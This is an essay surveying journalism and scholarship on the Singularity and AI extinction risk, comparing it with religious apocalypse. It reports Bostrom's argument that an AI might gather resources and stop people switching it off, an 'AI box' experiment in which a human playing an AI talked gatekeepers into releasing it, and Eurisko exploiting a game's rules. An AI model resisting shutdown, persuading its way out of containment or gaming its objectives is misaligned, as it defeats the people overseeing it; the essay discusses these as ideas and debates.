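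He began with a real program, Eurisko, which taught itself a naval war game in 1981. After playing ten thousand matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them expendable. It won a national tournament against human players, who insisted on changing the rules. The next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko was nowhere near superintelligent and had no malice toward its imaginary sailors. Its designers had given it a goal without ruling out the methods they would find repugnant.

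Khatchadourian then explained what Bostrom thought would happen if a far more capable system had an equally harmless goal. More resources and better technology make almost any goal easier to achieve, and a machine can't achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. So a system whose only goal was to win a game might still gather resources and prevent people from turning it off. Bostrom called these "instrumental goals", because the machine would pursue them as means to its final goal. It might take as little notice of people as people take of ants. This argument answers the question that *The Independent* left open. But it is only about what a machine might do, and it assumes that the machine would pursue its final goal rigidly, as Bostrom believed.

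Khatchadourian also quoted Good's condition that the machine must be docile, which Grossman had left out in *Time*.

The objections in the profile are mostly about whether an intelligence explosion can happen. Nobody fully understands what intelligence is, so nobody knows whether it can increase without limit. A program might need slow experience of the world, which clever redesign cannot replace, and software that rewrites itself might break. Khatchadourian added that no programmer had yet written code that could substantially improve itself, which was a fair objection in 2015. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, dismissed the fear as a "Frankenstein complex". But he conceded that the field would one day have to face the deeper questions, and said that much of the disagreement was about time scale, which would mean that the critics doubted the warning's urgency more than its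 logic.

The religious comparison came from Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who had called the Singularity a new religion in Kushner's profile of Kurzweil. He told Khatchadourian that the debate looked like one about technology but was "really about religion". Khatchadourian did not adopt this view, but he included many details that might lead readers to it. Bostrom wore an ankle band engraved with contact details for Alcor, a facility in Arizona that was to freeze his body when he died. He drank vegetable smoothies to save time and had written for years about defeating death. Khatchadourian found "moments of messianic urgency" in Bostrom's book. The profiles of Kurzweil had included similar details, such as his 150 pills a day, but little about why he might be right or wrong. Khatchadourian gave readers enough of Bostrom's argument to weigh it for themselves.

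Khatchadourian blamed the poor quality of the debate on where it had taken place, which was on blogs and in the popular press instead of in peer-reviewed journals. As a result, each side had appeared "in caricature", with headlines about either doom or a reprieve. His own article ran under the question of whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction".

He also reported that scientists had grown less sceptical since the Asilomar meeting of 2009. In early 2015, Tegmark hosted a meeting in Puerto Rico that ended with an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, which called for more work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Between the two meetings, programs that learn from large amounts of data had begun to do things that researchers had thought were decades away. Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted in October 2014 that machines would need at least twenty more years to describe the contents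 of a picture. Google announced a program that wrote captions a month later. (Poggio replied that the program did not understand what it saw.)

### The warning moves to the companies

In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. The essay appeared in *Time*, which had run a cover story about immortality twelve years earlier. This time Yudkowsky addressed the magazine's readers directly, without a reporter, and did not promise that technology would rescue them.

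In the excerpts that spread most widely, Yudkowsky argued from engineering. In other fields, people learn by failing and trying again. He told readers of Time that if the first machine smarter than people goes wrong, nobody will be left to try again, so the first serious attempt has to succeed. He wrote that anyone who held AI research to the standards for a bridge that carries a few thousand cars would have to shut the field down the next day. His argument depends mainly on the premise that failure would kill everyone, so a critic has to dispute that premise. Many critics attacked his remedy, because he also wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

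Business Insider reported on Yudkowsky's essay plainly, calling it "alarming" and describing him as a researcher who had worked on the subject since 2001. It said the letter had 1,125 signatures and explained why he had not signed. The essay also came up at a White House press briefing. Ten years earlier, a proposal like the essay's would very likely have appeared in an article about a strange subculture.

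On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. In 2015, Khatchadourian had overheard Hinton tell Bostrom that he expected no human-level AI before 2070.

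The sentence doesn't name any version of the Singularity, attribute wishes to any machine or contain an argument, so reporters had very little to explain apart from the list of signatories. It also raised the obvious question of why people who think their product might kill everyone would go on making it.

A popular explanation for the warnings was money. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* called Altman's talk of the most important and scary project in human history a marketing strategy, and quoted Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times* as saying that "AI doomsaying is absolutely everywhere right now". Religion News Service later carried a similar argument by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose slogan was "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". They granted that some signatories were sincerely worried, but thought that others were using the danger as "a splashy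 way to hype their power" and attract investment.

Reporters who call the Singularity a rapture take its believers to be sincere but deluded. To accuse them of marketing is to treat them as clear-headed and dishonest instead. The charge of marketing is plausible for a company that sells AI, but it fits Hawking badly and doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wanted to close the companies down. Neither accusation settles whether the machines are dangerous. In November 2023, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* allowed that the doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but said that others were exploiting them.

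By 2023, journalists disagreed publicly about the warnings, often within one magazine, and some found them silly. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* collected reactions to an article, co-written by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that compared AI to an aircraft that might crash with everyone aboard. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* called the article "bananas", and the researcher Jathan Sadowski said its writers were telling "scary sci-fi stories about AI with flashlights under their chins". But Anne Applebaum, also of *The Atlantic*, shared it.

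AI companies also adopted the word "singularity." In June 2025, Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already past the event horizon. The phrase "event horizon" belongs to Vinge's school, but Altman went on to forecast steady progress in which people soon take each wonder for granted, which is closer to Kurzweil's view. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 about people mixing the schools in this way.

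### "Prophet", "herald" and "doomer"

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Large newspapers and magazines reviewed it, and reviewers still used some of the words from earlier coverage.

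Journalists kept using the word "prophet" in both friendly and unfriendly articles. In a profile titled *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a *New York Times* reporter called Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". The Indian newspaper *DT Next* reprinted the profile as *DoomsdAI*. The reporter wrote a good deal about Yudkowsky's beard and hats, but also set out his argument. It depends on instrumental goals, an intelligence explosion, and the idea that intelligence and kindness are separate traits, so a machine does not become friendlier as it gets smarter. The reporter raised objections, among them that researchers had made progress in understanding the inner workings of AI models, and printed the replies.

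The reporter was not persuaded by the extreme version, and worried less about "*Terminator*-style takeovers" than about mundane ways in which AI could lead to disaster. The Terminator had by then become shorthand for the version that sensible people reject. In 2011 Schwall had to explain to *Businessweek* why even one chance in a billion was too high. By 2025 this reporter could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5 and 10 percent and call himself "a tame moderate".

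A contributor to The Spectator called Yudkowsky "the leading prophet of AI doom" and took his argument seriously. The article described a 2002 experiment that resembles Vinge's story of the prisoner with slow-witted jailers. A person played a dangerous AI locked in a box and had two hours to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, with nothing to offer in return. At least two gatekeepers opened the box. The writer then described an elderly man in New Jersey who packed his bags to meet a chatbot called Big Sis Billie in New York and died after a fall on the way to his train. His case supports the claim that software can talk people into things, although the chatbot had no plan to take over.

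The columnist Ross Douthat used religious language openly when he introduced the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo on his *New York Times* programme in 2025. He called Kokotajlo a "herald of the apocalypse" and described his forecast that "some kind of machine god" might arrive by 2027 and either usher in a strange utopia or threaten to kill everyone. This introduction combined the rapture and the takeover much as *Businessweek*'s sentence did, but Douthat presented paradise and slaughter as alternatives and then let Kokotajlo explain himself.

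"Doomer" is a newer term, and writers use it as a label for a faction. The subheading of Wong's (2025) *Atlantic* article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, called the industry's apocalyptic voices more panicked "and harder to dismiss". That description covers both the speakers' state of mind and their case. The New York Times reported that "doomer" had become an insult in Washington.

### Reviews that called it a religion

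The harshest comparison also came from the *New York Times*, about two weeks before its profile. Its reviewer wrote that the book "reads like a Scientology manual", in a passage reproduced by the review site Book Marks, and likened reading it to being trapped in a room with irritating students on magic mushrooms. The complaint is mostly about the book's style, including its parables and the extra notes that readers reach by scanning codes. Book Marks set the review beside a tougher criticism from Adam Becker in *The Atlantic*, who wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on "flat assertions and shaky analogies" and never make a scientific case. Readers can check Becker's objection against the book.

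Grace Byron's review for the *Washington Post*, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal ran as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, began by comparing the world of AI to "an arcane religion" with its own priests and worshippers. The worshippers were people who had fallen in love with chatbots, and Byron discussed the people who expect extinction only later. She defined the singularity as the moment when AI systems improve themselves until they are superintelligent, which is Good's idea under Vinge's name. She wrote that AI would "seek to destroy humanity", then gave the authors' reason, which is that human bodies consist of atoms a machine might prefer to use for something else, and people would have nothing to offer it in trade. On that reasoning, destroying humanity would be a side effect or a means rather than its goal. Still, Byron gave readers a reason for the threat, which *Businessweek*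 had not done in 2011.

Gareth Watkins based his whole *New Statesman* review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), on the religious reading. He described Yudkowsky's circle as "an often racist cult" and the machine Yudkowsky imagined as God in the form of the most powerful superhero. He borrowed the critic Frank Kermode's idea that people invent stories about the end of the world because they live in the middle of history and want it to have a shape. Watkins connected this with the death of Yudkowsky's younger brother in 2004, and quoted the grieving, godless eulogy Yudkowsky wrote for him. He concluded that Yudkowsky had never really been writing about AI, but "about and against death".

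This may well be good biography. Arc, a magazine about religion and politics, quoted Yudkowsky's 1998 declaration that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". At the time, he did not know whether the Singularity would improve people or take them apart for their atoms. He later changed his mind completely. The word "rapture" suits the young man of 1998 fairly well but suits the 2025 book badly, because nobody in the book is saved. Watkins noticed the change and divided Yudkowsky's thinking into three stages: ecstasy, hope that designers could give AI human values, and despair. He read all three as responses to mortality.

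Near the end of his review, Watkins wrote that he could not say whether AI would one day kill us all. Eleven years earlier, a reporter for the same magazine had visited a similar group of researchers and thought the important thing about them was how they differed from religious doomsayers.

### Reviews that asked whether it was true

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* rejected Watkins's approach in advance. It argued that reviewers like to use a book to reflect on its author or the cultural moment, but that if a book claims everyone will die, "the only question that matters" is whether the claim is correct. Kraus (2025) took the same position in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, written for the legal and security site *Lawfare*. His headline describes gaps in the argument and does not diagnose the people who believe it.

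Some of the plain coverage was harsh. The Spectator had praised the book, but in *The end is nigh* another of its reviewers called it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", weak technical analysis and terrible geopolitics. The geopolitical objection was to Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal that the great powers watch AI research everywhere and attack any country that breaks the ban. The reviewer thought this would carry a huge risk of starting a nuclear war, and asked whether China would really stand by while the United States bombed North Korea over a research project. This objection concerns only the remedy. If it is right, the danger could still be as great as the book claims, and nobody would have a safe way to stop it.

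The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* that Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade, while the *New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. Marcus placed the truth somewhere in between and advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

### When employees gave the warning

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. Fortune (2026) ran an article about why Coxon's "AI apocalypse" warning had gone viral. The word "apocalypse" still appeared, but this warning came from a former AI company researcher rather than an inventor or the founder of a small charity.

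Warnings from a company's own employees are worth printing because the employees may know things that outsiders don't, but reporters usually can't check what they know. A story can easily end up relying on a job title as evidence. The computer scientist Cal Newport objected to coverage of this kind. When several Anthropic employees said online that the type of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, they set off what Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, called "a tsunami of media attention". His title follows an old tradition of treating superintelligence as a story for the credulous. But his first point was the engineering claim that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to build a superintelligent machine. He also thought the attempt could do harm even if it failed.

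## The case that the religious description is accurate

Most reporters and reviewers who called the Singularity a religion did so only in passing. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, has argued the point in a book and several articles, including *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008).

People who call the Singularity a religion may mean that it resembles one, that it descends from one, or that its believers accept it without evidence. A scholar can show resemblance by comparing religious texts with texts about the Singularity. Showing descent also requires tracing how the ideas passed from one to the other, and showing blind faith requires examining the evidence believers offer. Geraci argues for resemblance and descent. The journalists who wrote of faith and cults mostly meant that believers lacked evidence, and a reader can accept Geraci's argument without agreeing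 with them.

### An old story with new parts

In the 2008 article, Geraci identified three things that early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers had in common. They felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, added that they thought God would act soon and had already decided the outcome. The texts he has in mind include Revelation, Paul's letters and some Jewish works that most Bibles leave out, such as 1 Enoch and 4 Ezra.

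He then turned to the popular books of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose ideas Kurzweil made famous. Both men were unhappy with the human body because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thought. This unhappiness corresponds to the ancient writers' alienation. Evolution takes the place of God's plan, since both men expected it to rescue people through technology and neither thought anyone could stop it. The new kingdom is cyberspace, where machines and uploaded minds would live before turning the cosmos into one thinking computer. The glorified body is a program, which might run in a robot at first and later need no physical body. The resurrection of the dead also has a counterpart, since both men expected future minds to simulate dead people so closely that the copy would be as good as the original.

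Geraci named this kind of popular science "Apocalyptic AI". *Artificial Revelations*, in the Berliner Gazette, quoted his view that the genre's promises are "almost identical" to those of the older traditions.

The table below tests that verdict. The lines from 1 Enoch come from *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from one of Geraci's later books. Most of the modern quotations come from his 2010 article or from *Machines of Loving Grace* (Becker, 2025), a chapter of science writer Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*.

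| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | The believers' own words | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail" (1 Enoch) | Moravec: the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" is the worst aspect of death | Fairly well, though 1 Enoch blames oppressors and Moravec blames biology |
| An end that is near | God will soon defeat evil | Vinge, in 1986: "we're falling into a technological singularity" | Well |
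| An end that is certain | God has settled the outcome | Kurzweil: a computer that reaches the human level "will necessarily soar past it" | Well for Kurzweil, poorly for Vinge, who described how his forecast could fail |
| A new world | "a new heaven shall appear" (1 Enoch) | Kurzweil: "dumb" matter will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" | Well |
| New bodies | Angelic bodies, free of sin | Kurzweil: in a virtual world, "a virtual body will do just fine" | Partly |
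| Return of the dead | God raises them | Kurzweil, on his father: "I will be able to talk to this re-creation" | Partly, because he would be a copy |
| Judgement | God separates saints from sinners | None in Kurzweil | Poorly |
| A religious purpose | To live with God | Kurzweil: a "spiritual quest" and the need for a new religion | Partly, because there is no God |

The religious description fits well on the whole, and Kurzweil supplied some of the best evidence for it. He called the work a "spiritual quest" in a 1999 book and referred to the need for a new religion in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Geraci credited such authors with "intellectual honesty" about their spiritual claims and thought that most commentators had missed it. Kurzweil's website keeps a copy of *God in the Machine* (O'Gieblyn, 2017), an essay about transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to overcome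 the limits of the human body and mind.

Vinge, one of the idea's founders, noticed the likeness to religion but thought that the evidence set the Singularity apart. In the afterword to a 1986 novel, which Becker quotes, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 should coincide with "objective evidence" of a coming Singularity.

The comparison needs some care when it comes to bodies. Geraci points out that most apocalyptic believers objected only to the sinful bodies that people have now. They wanted better bodies, whereas Kurzweil's uploads can do without them. Kevin Warwick, another author Geraci includes in the group, expected people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

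The larger gap in the comparison is judgement. In Revelation, some people are saved and others are not, depending largely on how they have lived. At a festival in 2024, someone asked Kurzweil whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years. He said "Absolutely," and the only condition he mentioned was the medical one of staying alive for another five years, with no moral requirement.

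Whether this makes belief in the Singularity a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to what lies above and below the human. Belief in the Singularity easily fits that definition, but so does much philosophy. Chidester also uses the term "authentic fake" for fraudulent practices that still give people a community and a sense of transcendence. Geraci thinks the movement around uploading is a clear example.

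### Where the pattern came from

Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) also argues that such views "borrow from" Judaism and Christianity. Borrowing is harder to show than resemblance. Scholars who want to know whether one scribe copied another look for shared mistakes, because two careful scribes will agree on the correct text anyway. By that standard, a shared fear of death is weak evidence of borrowing, since nearly everyone fears death. A shared detail that the newer writers didn't need would be stronger evidence.

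Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, suggest one striking parallel. Some Christians expect history to end in two stages: Jesus will reign on earth for a thousand years, and then God will destroy the earth and create a New Jerusalem. Moravec likewise expected robots to give people an easy life on earth, which he called a "comfortable tribalism", before biological life gives way to machines. However, an engineer with no religious background could arrive at the same order, because machines that can do people's jobs would presumably come before machines that can hold people's minds.

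Another candidate comes from *About the "Singularity"* (2013), a post on the blog of the *Kenyon Review*, a literary magazine. The post noted that in Hinduism and Buddhism, memories and personality do not carry over from one life to the next, whereas the religions of the Near East, like Kurzweil, promise that the same mind will survive. It concluded that the Singularity follows a habit of Western thought since the Enlightenment of putting the human being in the place of God. The intelligence that Kurzweil foresees knows everything, spreads through the universe and creates new beings. The two kinds of immortality do differ, but anyone who hoped to live on as software would probably want to keep their memories, whatever religion they grew up with.

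Geraci also compared the West with Japan. If religion shapes what people expect of machines, a country with different religions should have different expectations. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and when industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci found that the Japanese tend to welcome robots into ordinary life, without the Western hope of leaving the body behind. This fits his theory, but he was comparing American books about the end of history with Japanese attitudes to machines on a factory floor. He called this work a tentative first step and said scholars had no idea what a study of India would show.

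He also conceded that nobody could have predicted from a study of ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. Because the connection is visible only in hindsight, it is easier to find and harder to test.

Science fiction is a more direct source for Moravec's ideas than Revelation. According to Geraci's *Engineering Prophecies*, Moravec took ideas from Arthur C. Clarke and other novelists and first published his argument in 1978 in *Analog*, a magazine best known for science fiction. Those novelists grew up in a largely Christian culture, so Revelation could plausibly have influenced Moravec through them. But the evidence that the novelists influenced Moravec is much stronger than the evidence that Revelation influenced the novelists.

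### Stories with no rescue

In the extract from his later book, Geraci wrote that apocalyptic believers are fundamentally optimistic, because they expect a better world to follow the end of this one. He prefers to call Hollywood films that stop at the destruction "eschatological", meaning about the end of times, rather than apocalyptic. His theory therefore leaves out the machine takeover, in which nobody is rescued.

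In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) tried to apply the religious description to the pessimists as well. Thelot divided the typical apocalyptic story into six stages: the world is corrupt, a prophet gives a warning, a period of trials follows, humanity comes close to destruction, somebody intervenes, and a utopia begins. In the AI version, the human body is the corrupt world and mass unemployment is the trial. A superintelligence with the wrong values is the Antichrist, who deceives people by pretending to be good, and the researcher who gives it the right values is the saviour.

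But few people believe all six stages. Thelot took the imperfect body and the utopia mainly from optimists like Kurzweil, and the danger of extinction from pessimists like Yudkowsky. The template is also too broad. As an example of a secular intervention, Thelot mentions scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do sometimes hit planets, and an accurate report of one on its way would fit several of the stages.

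Thelot nevertheless concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". A resemblance to religion can't support that conclusion by itself. Thelot makes a better argument by citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world. This long record of failure is a fair reason to start out sceptical of the next prediction, but it can't replace examining the reasons for that prediction.

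Becker argues that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as those who expect it to solve every problem, a view Religion News Service quoted from an article in *The Atlantic*. He connects the two camps by who benefits rather than by appealing to Revelation, so his claim could be true even if neither camp knew of the Rapture.

### The charge of faith without evidence

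Geraci does not claim that the forecasts are false. He wrote in 2010 that the promises matter for public debate "whether or not they are plausible", and that many experts found them plausible. He came closer to a verdict in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), where he wrote that no apocalyptic vision had yet come true, so the parallels gave some reason for doubt. But he thought Kurzweil's charts of computing power were at least more promising than a vision somebody had in the night. He also doubted, for reasons that don't depend on the comparison with religion, that better email software and warehouse robots would lead to immortal machines, partly because exponential growth runs into limits on resources and partly because the leap was so large.

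John Horgan was much less patient. He complained in *Scientific American* that Vance had implied in the *Times* that readers should take the Singularity seriously because clever, successful people believe in it. Horgan answered that he knew clever, successful Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith made resurrection and reincarnation no more credible.

Horgan also disputed Kurzweil's argument that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. He replied that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent the previous decade or two discovering more complexity, and that ten years of work on the human genome had brought little medical benefit. That is a reasonable objection to plans to copy the brain, but it does not rule out an intelligent machine that works in some other way.

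When Horgan wrote of a "cult" and called a Singularity conference "a revival meeting for the faithful", he meant that these people believed in the Singularity without good reason. Unlike Geraci, he did not compare the structure of the belief with Christianity. He even began to wonder whether Kurzweil still believed in the Singularity or was now promoting it to sell books, lectures and food supplements, in which case the religious description would not fit him.

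Four years later Erik Sofge argued, in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, that faith in the Singularity came from science fiction. He observed that novelists and film-makers tend not to explain how a machine becomes self-aware. In Vinge's 1981 story *True Names*, the first self-aware program grows by accident from abandoned government code, and Vinge covers this in a few paragraphs near the end. In *The Terminator*, the military computer simply "got smart". Sofge thought believers had made the same omission in real life. He wrote that such an unexplained leap, which science-fiction writers call hand-waving, is also called faith.

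He also noticed that Vinge's 1993 paper cites a short story by Greg Bear to illustrate how fast the change might come, and compared Vinge to a prophet quoting scripture. This is a good joke but unfair to the paper, in which Vinge also discussed estimates of the brain's computing power and explained how he could be wrong.

Sofge's better point was that fast hardware doesn't produce a mind by itself. He quoted Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist, who said that nobody who has written code expects a program to work perfectly at the first attempt and start "bootstrapping itself to godhood". (Naam also said that engineers were only building better specialised systems, not moving towards general ones. That looks wrong now that one language model can write poems, translate letters and program computers.) Sofge accepted that intelligent machines might be possible, but he objected to people who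 were certain of it and couldn't say how it would happen.

Becker examined Kurzweil's evidence more closely than either of them. Kurzweil's chart shows the great events in evolution and technology occurring at shorter and shorter intervals up to the present. Becker suspects that this pattern comes from the observer's position in time. Most people can name many individuals from the twentieth century, a few from the seventeenth and hardly any from the twelfth, and a list of milestones has the same bias toward the recent past. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics and the germ theory of disease, among other things that don't fit the curve.

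Becker argues that even real exponential trends end. His example is the speed of travel. For thousands of years nobody could reliably go faster than a horse, at about 35 miles an hour. Trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets then raised the speed, each taking over as the last reached its limit, which is how Kurzweil expects computing to continue. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour on the way back from the moon, and their record still stood when Becker wrote. He also cites economists who found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

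These are strong objections to Kurzweil's claim that the trend is a law, but they are less useful for predicting where it will stop. Human speed rose about seven-hundredfold before it levelled off, and computers could likewise far surpass people before they level off. Good's argument also depends on machines doing the research rather than on a chart. In that case, the effort that Becker's economists measured could grow without more human researchers.

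Becker concludes that Kurzweil is "just mistaken", not crazy or stupid, and that his extraordinary claims lack the extraordinary evidence they need. Many of the forecasts Kurzweil attached dates to have also failed. Calling him mistaken is milder than accusing him of faith, because it grants that he offered evidence. Becker uses the idea of salvation to explain why the mistake appeals to people. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, at 57, and Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills so that a future AI can rebuild him. Becker ends his account of life after the Singularity with the thought that "nobody's dad would die". The portrait is sad and convincing, but the source of Kurzweil's belief doesn't settle whether it is true.

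### What the belief does to the present

Jaron Lanier was more interested in how such a belief makes people behave. The bookseller Powell's published *An Apocalypse of Self-Abdication*, an excerpt from his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*. Lanier grew up in rural New Mexico, where petrol stations and hardware shops displayed paintings of the Rapture that showed cars crashing because their virtuous drivers had vanished. He thought books about the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as Rapture images were in evangelical bookshops.

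Lanier did not object to the hope itself, and allowed that people might well turn into something more wonderful over thousands or millions of years. In his view, a sense of timing separates sanity from fanaticism. Someone who expects the Rapture soon may lose interest in the problems of this life, and may even welcome war and tolerate other people's poverty and disease in the hope of bringing it on. In the same way, an engineer who expects the Singularity soon may stop designing technology to serve people and start preparing for the event. Lanier added that the Rapture and the Singularity have one thing in common: "they can never be verified by the living".

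Lanier's example of the damage is small. Friends of his at Microsoft had designed features that guess what a writer wants, so Word may treat text as an indented outline at the wrong moment. Lanier thought the real function of such features was to promote the idea that computers are coming to understand people. He may be right, but designers who had never heard of the Singularity have also made irritating software. His point about verification is also only half right, because the living could certainly notice if 2045 passed without a Singularity.

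*The Singularity Prophets*, an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, gave better examples of neglect. Workers who label the data that AI systems learn from were earning a median of $2.75 an hour, and states and companies were using software to sort people by their faces. Meanwhile, several famous men had declared a future intelligence explosion to be the most important problem in the world. Even Stuart Russell, whom the writer considered one of the more measured, gave only a handful of pages in a 300-page book to the biases that AI systems pick up from their data. This shows what such authors chose to write about, but not that anyone would have fixed the other problems if they had chosen differently.

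The same writer compared the argument with Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. If everything is at stake, a tiny chance of disaster outweighs every other concern, and nobody needs to ask how good the evidence is. "And so what begins in rationalism ends in faith," the writer said. The comparison fits Schwall's remark in *Businessweek* that one chance in a billion would be too high, but not Yudkowsky's view, since he considers disaster very likely and therefore has to defend his estimate.

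Becker thinks the harm comes from talk of inevitability. Kurzweil writes that people *will* fill the universe with intelligence, never that they *could choose to*. If the future of technology is already fixed, the people who build it can't be responsible for what it does. Becker answers that Moore's law was "a decision" by computer industry executives, who spent enormous sums to keep it going. His criticism may be the most useful part of the religious comparison, because readers can check it against what believers write without deciding whether the machines will ever be built.

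Thelot asks who would be saved. Kurzweil has no last judgement, but uploading and space travel would cost money, and Thelot expects the rich to have access first. On this account, people would be divided by their ability to pay, as they are divided by judgement in Revelation, which would partly fill the gap in the table.

### Free publicity

Horgan thought journalists had been too kind. He described Vance's article in the *Times* as a "pro-Kurzweil press release". The article quoted a sceptic, a physicist who believed that innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on how one measures it, but Horgan wrote in *Scientific American* that the physicist sounded as kooky as Kurzweil.

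Geraci had collected other examples by the end of 2010. Kushner's profile in *Rolling Stone* quoted several of Kurzweil's opponents, but Geraci thought it still gave Kurzweil another place to win followers, and the *Chicago Tribune* soon quoted from it. The *Christian Science Monitor* printed an opinion piece by Kurzweil. *Scientific American*, whose website later carried Horgan's complaint about soft coverage, had published Kurzweil in 1999. In 2010 *Popular Science* described the students at Singularity University, a school Kurzweil co-founded in California, as "stunningly sane brainiacs out to change the world". Four years later it published an article in which Sofge described belief in the Singularity as faith.

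Geraci counted hostile coverage as promotion too. Most contributors to *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report thought the Singularity was impossible or a very long way off, yet he argued that the report showed the magazine's 385,000 readers that the subject was worth debating. By that measure, anyone who writes about the Singularity promotes it, including journalists and professors of religious studies. Horgan's complaint is narrower and easier to check, since anyone can look at how much room an article gives to competent critics.

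The attention does not seem to have hurt Kurzweil's projects. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme. Congress invited him to speak in favour of a bill on nanotechnology and later doubled its spending on the research, though he was one advocate among several. Geraci surveyed enthusiasts through robotics websites, and 30 percent of those who answered had read at least one book of the kind he studies. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before.

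## The case that the description distorts the arguments

In 2008 John Horgan, who later dismissed the *New York Times* article on Kurzweil as a puff piece, interviewed Yudkowsky for the video site Bloggingheads.tv. The interview did not go well, and Horgan explained years later in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

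Critics of the religious description say that reporters often made this mistake. They also say that a forecast can resemble religion without being wrong, that the Singularity Institute never promised anyone a rescue, and that a journalist can prejudice readers without writing anything false. Many of these critics supported the institute and wanted it to get better publicity, but their complaints are easy to check against the published arguments and articles.

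### Kurzweil as everybody's spokesman

In a second interview, Horgan asked Yudkowsky how his vision of the Singularity differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky listed eleven points. He did not think anyone could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, because AI is a software problem. He also didn't expect the first superhuman minds to come from people merging with machines. He pointed out that engineers had cars for a century before they could start fitting horses with robotic exoskeletons, and that such a horse would still lose a race against a car. When Horgan asked whether he had a shot at becoming a superintelligent cyborg, he answered that he didn't want to be one. He also thought that the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010, which is nearly the opposite of accelerating change.

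An objection to Kurzweil's graphs or his vitamin pills therefore doesn't count against Yudkowsky. Horgan had some excuse for confusing the two, since a reporter who found an old essay of Yudkowsky's could in good faith have taken him for an ally of Kurzweil. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), mentions this 1996 essay, in which Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 based on the steady doubling of computing speed. Yudkowsky later labelled the essay obsolete and dropped both the date and the reasoning.

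Members of LessWrong made a similar complaint in 2010 about Vance's article in the *Times*. One wrote that it made the standard mistake of combining many different ideas about what the Singularity would involve, gave Kurzweil far too much weight, included his dubious views on nutrition, and strengthened the impression that the Singularity was "just a geek-religious thing". Another searched the text for "Singularity Institute" and "Yudkowsky" and found neither. A third thought it was better than earlier mainstream articles and written with some respect. Horgan had attacked the same article for nearly the opposite reason, that it flattered the movement, but both criticisms were about how much room Vance gave Kurzweil.

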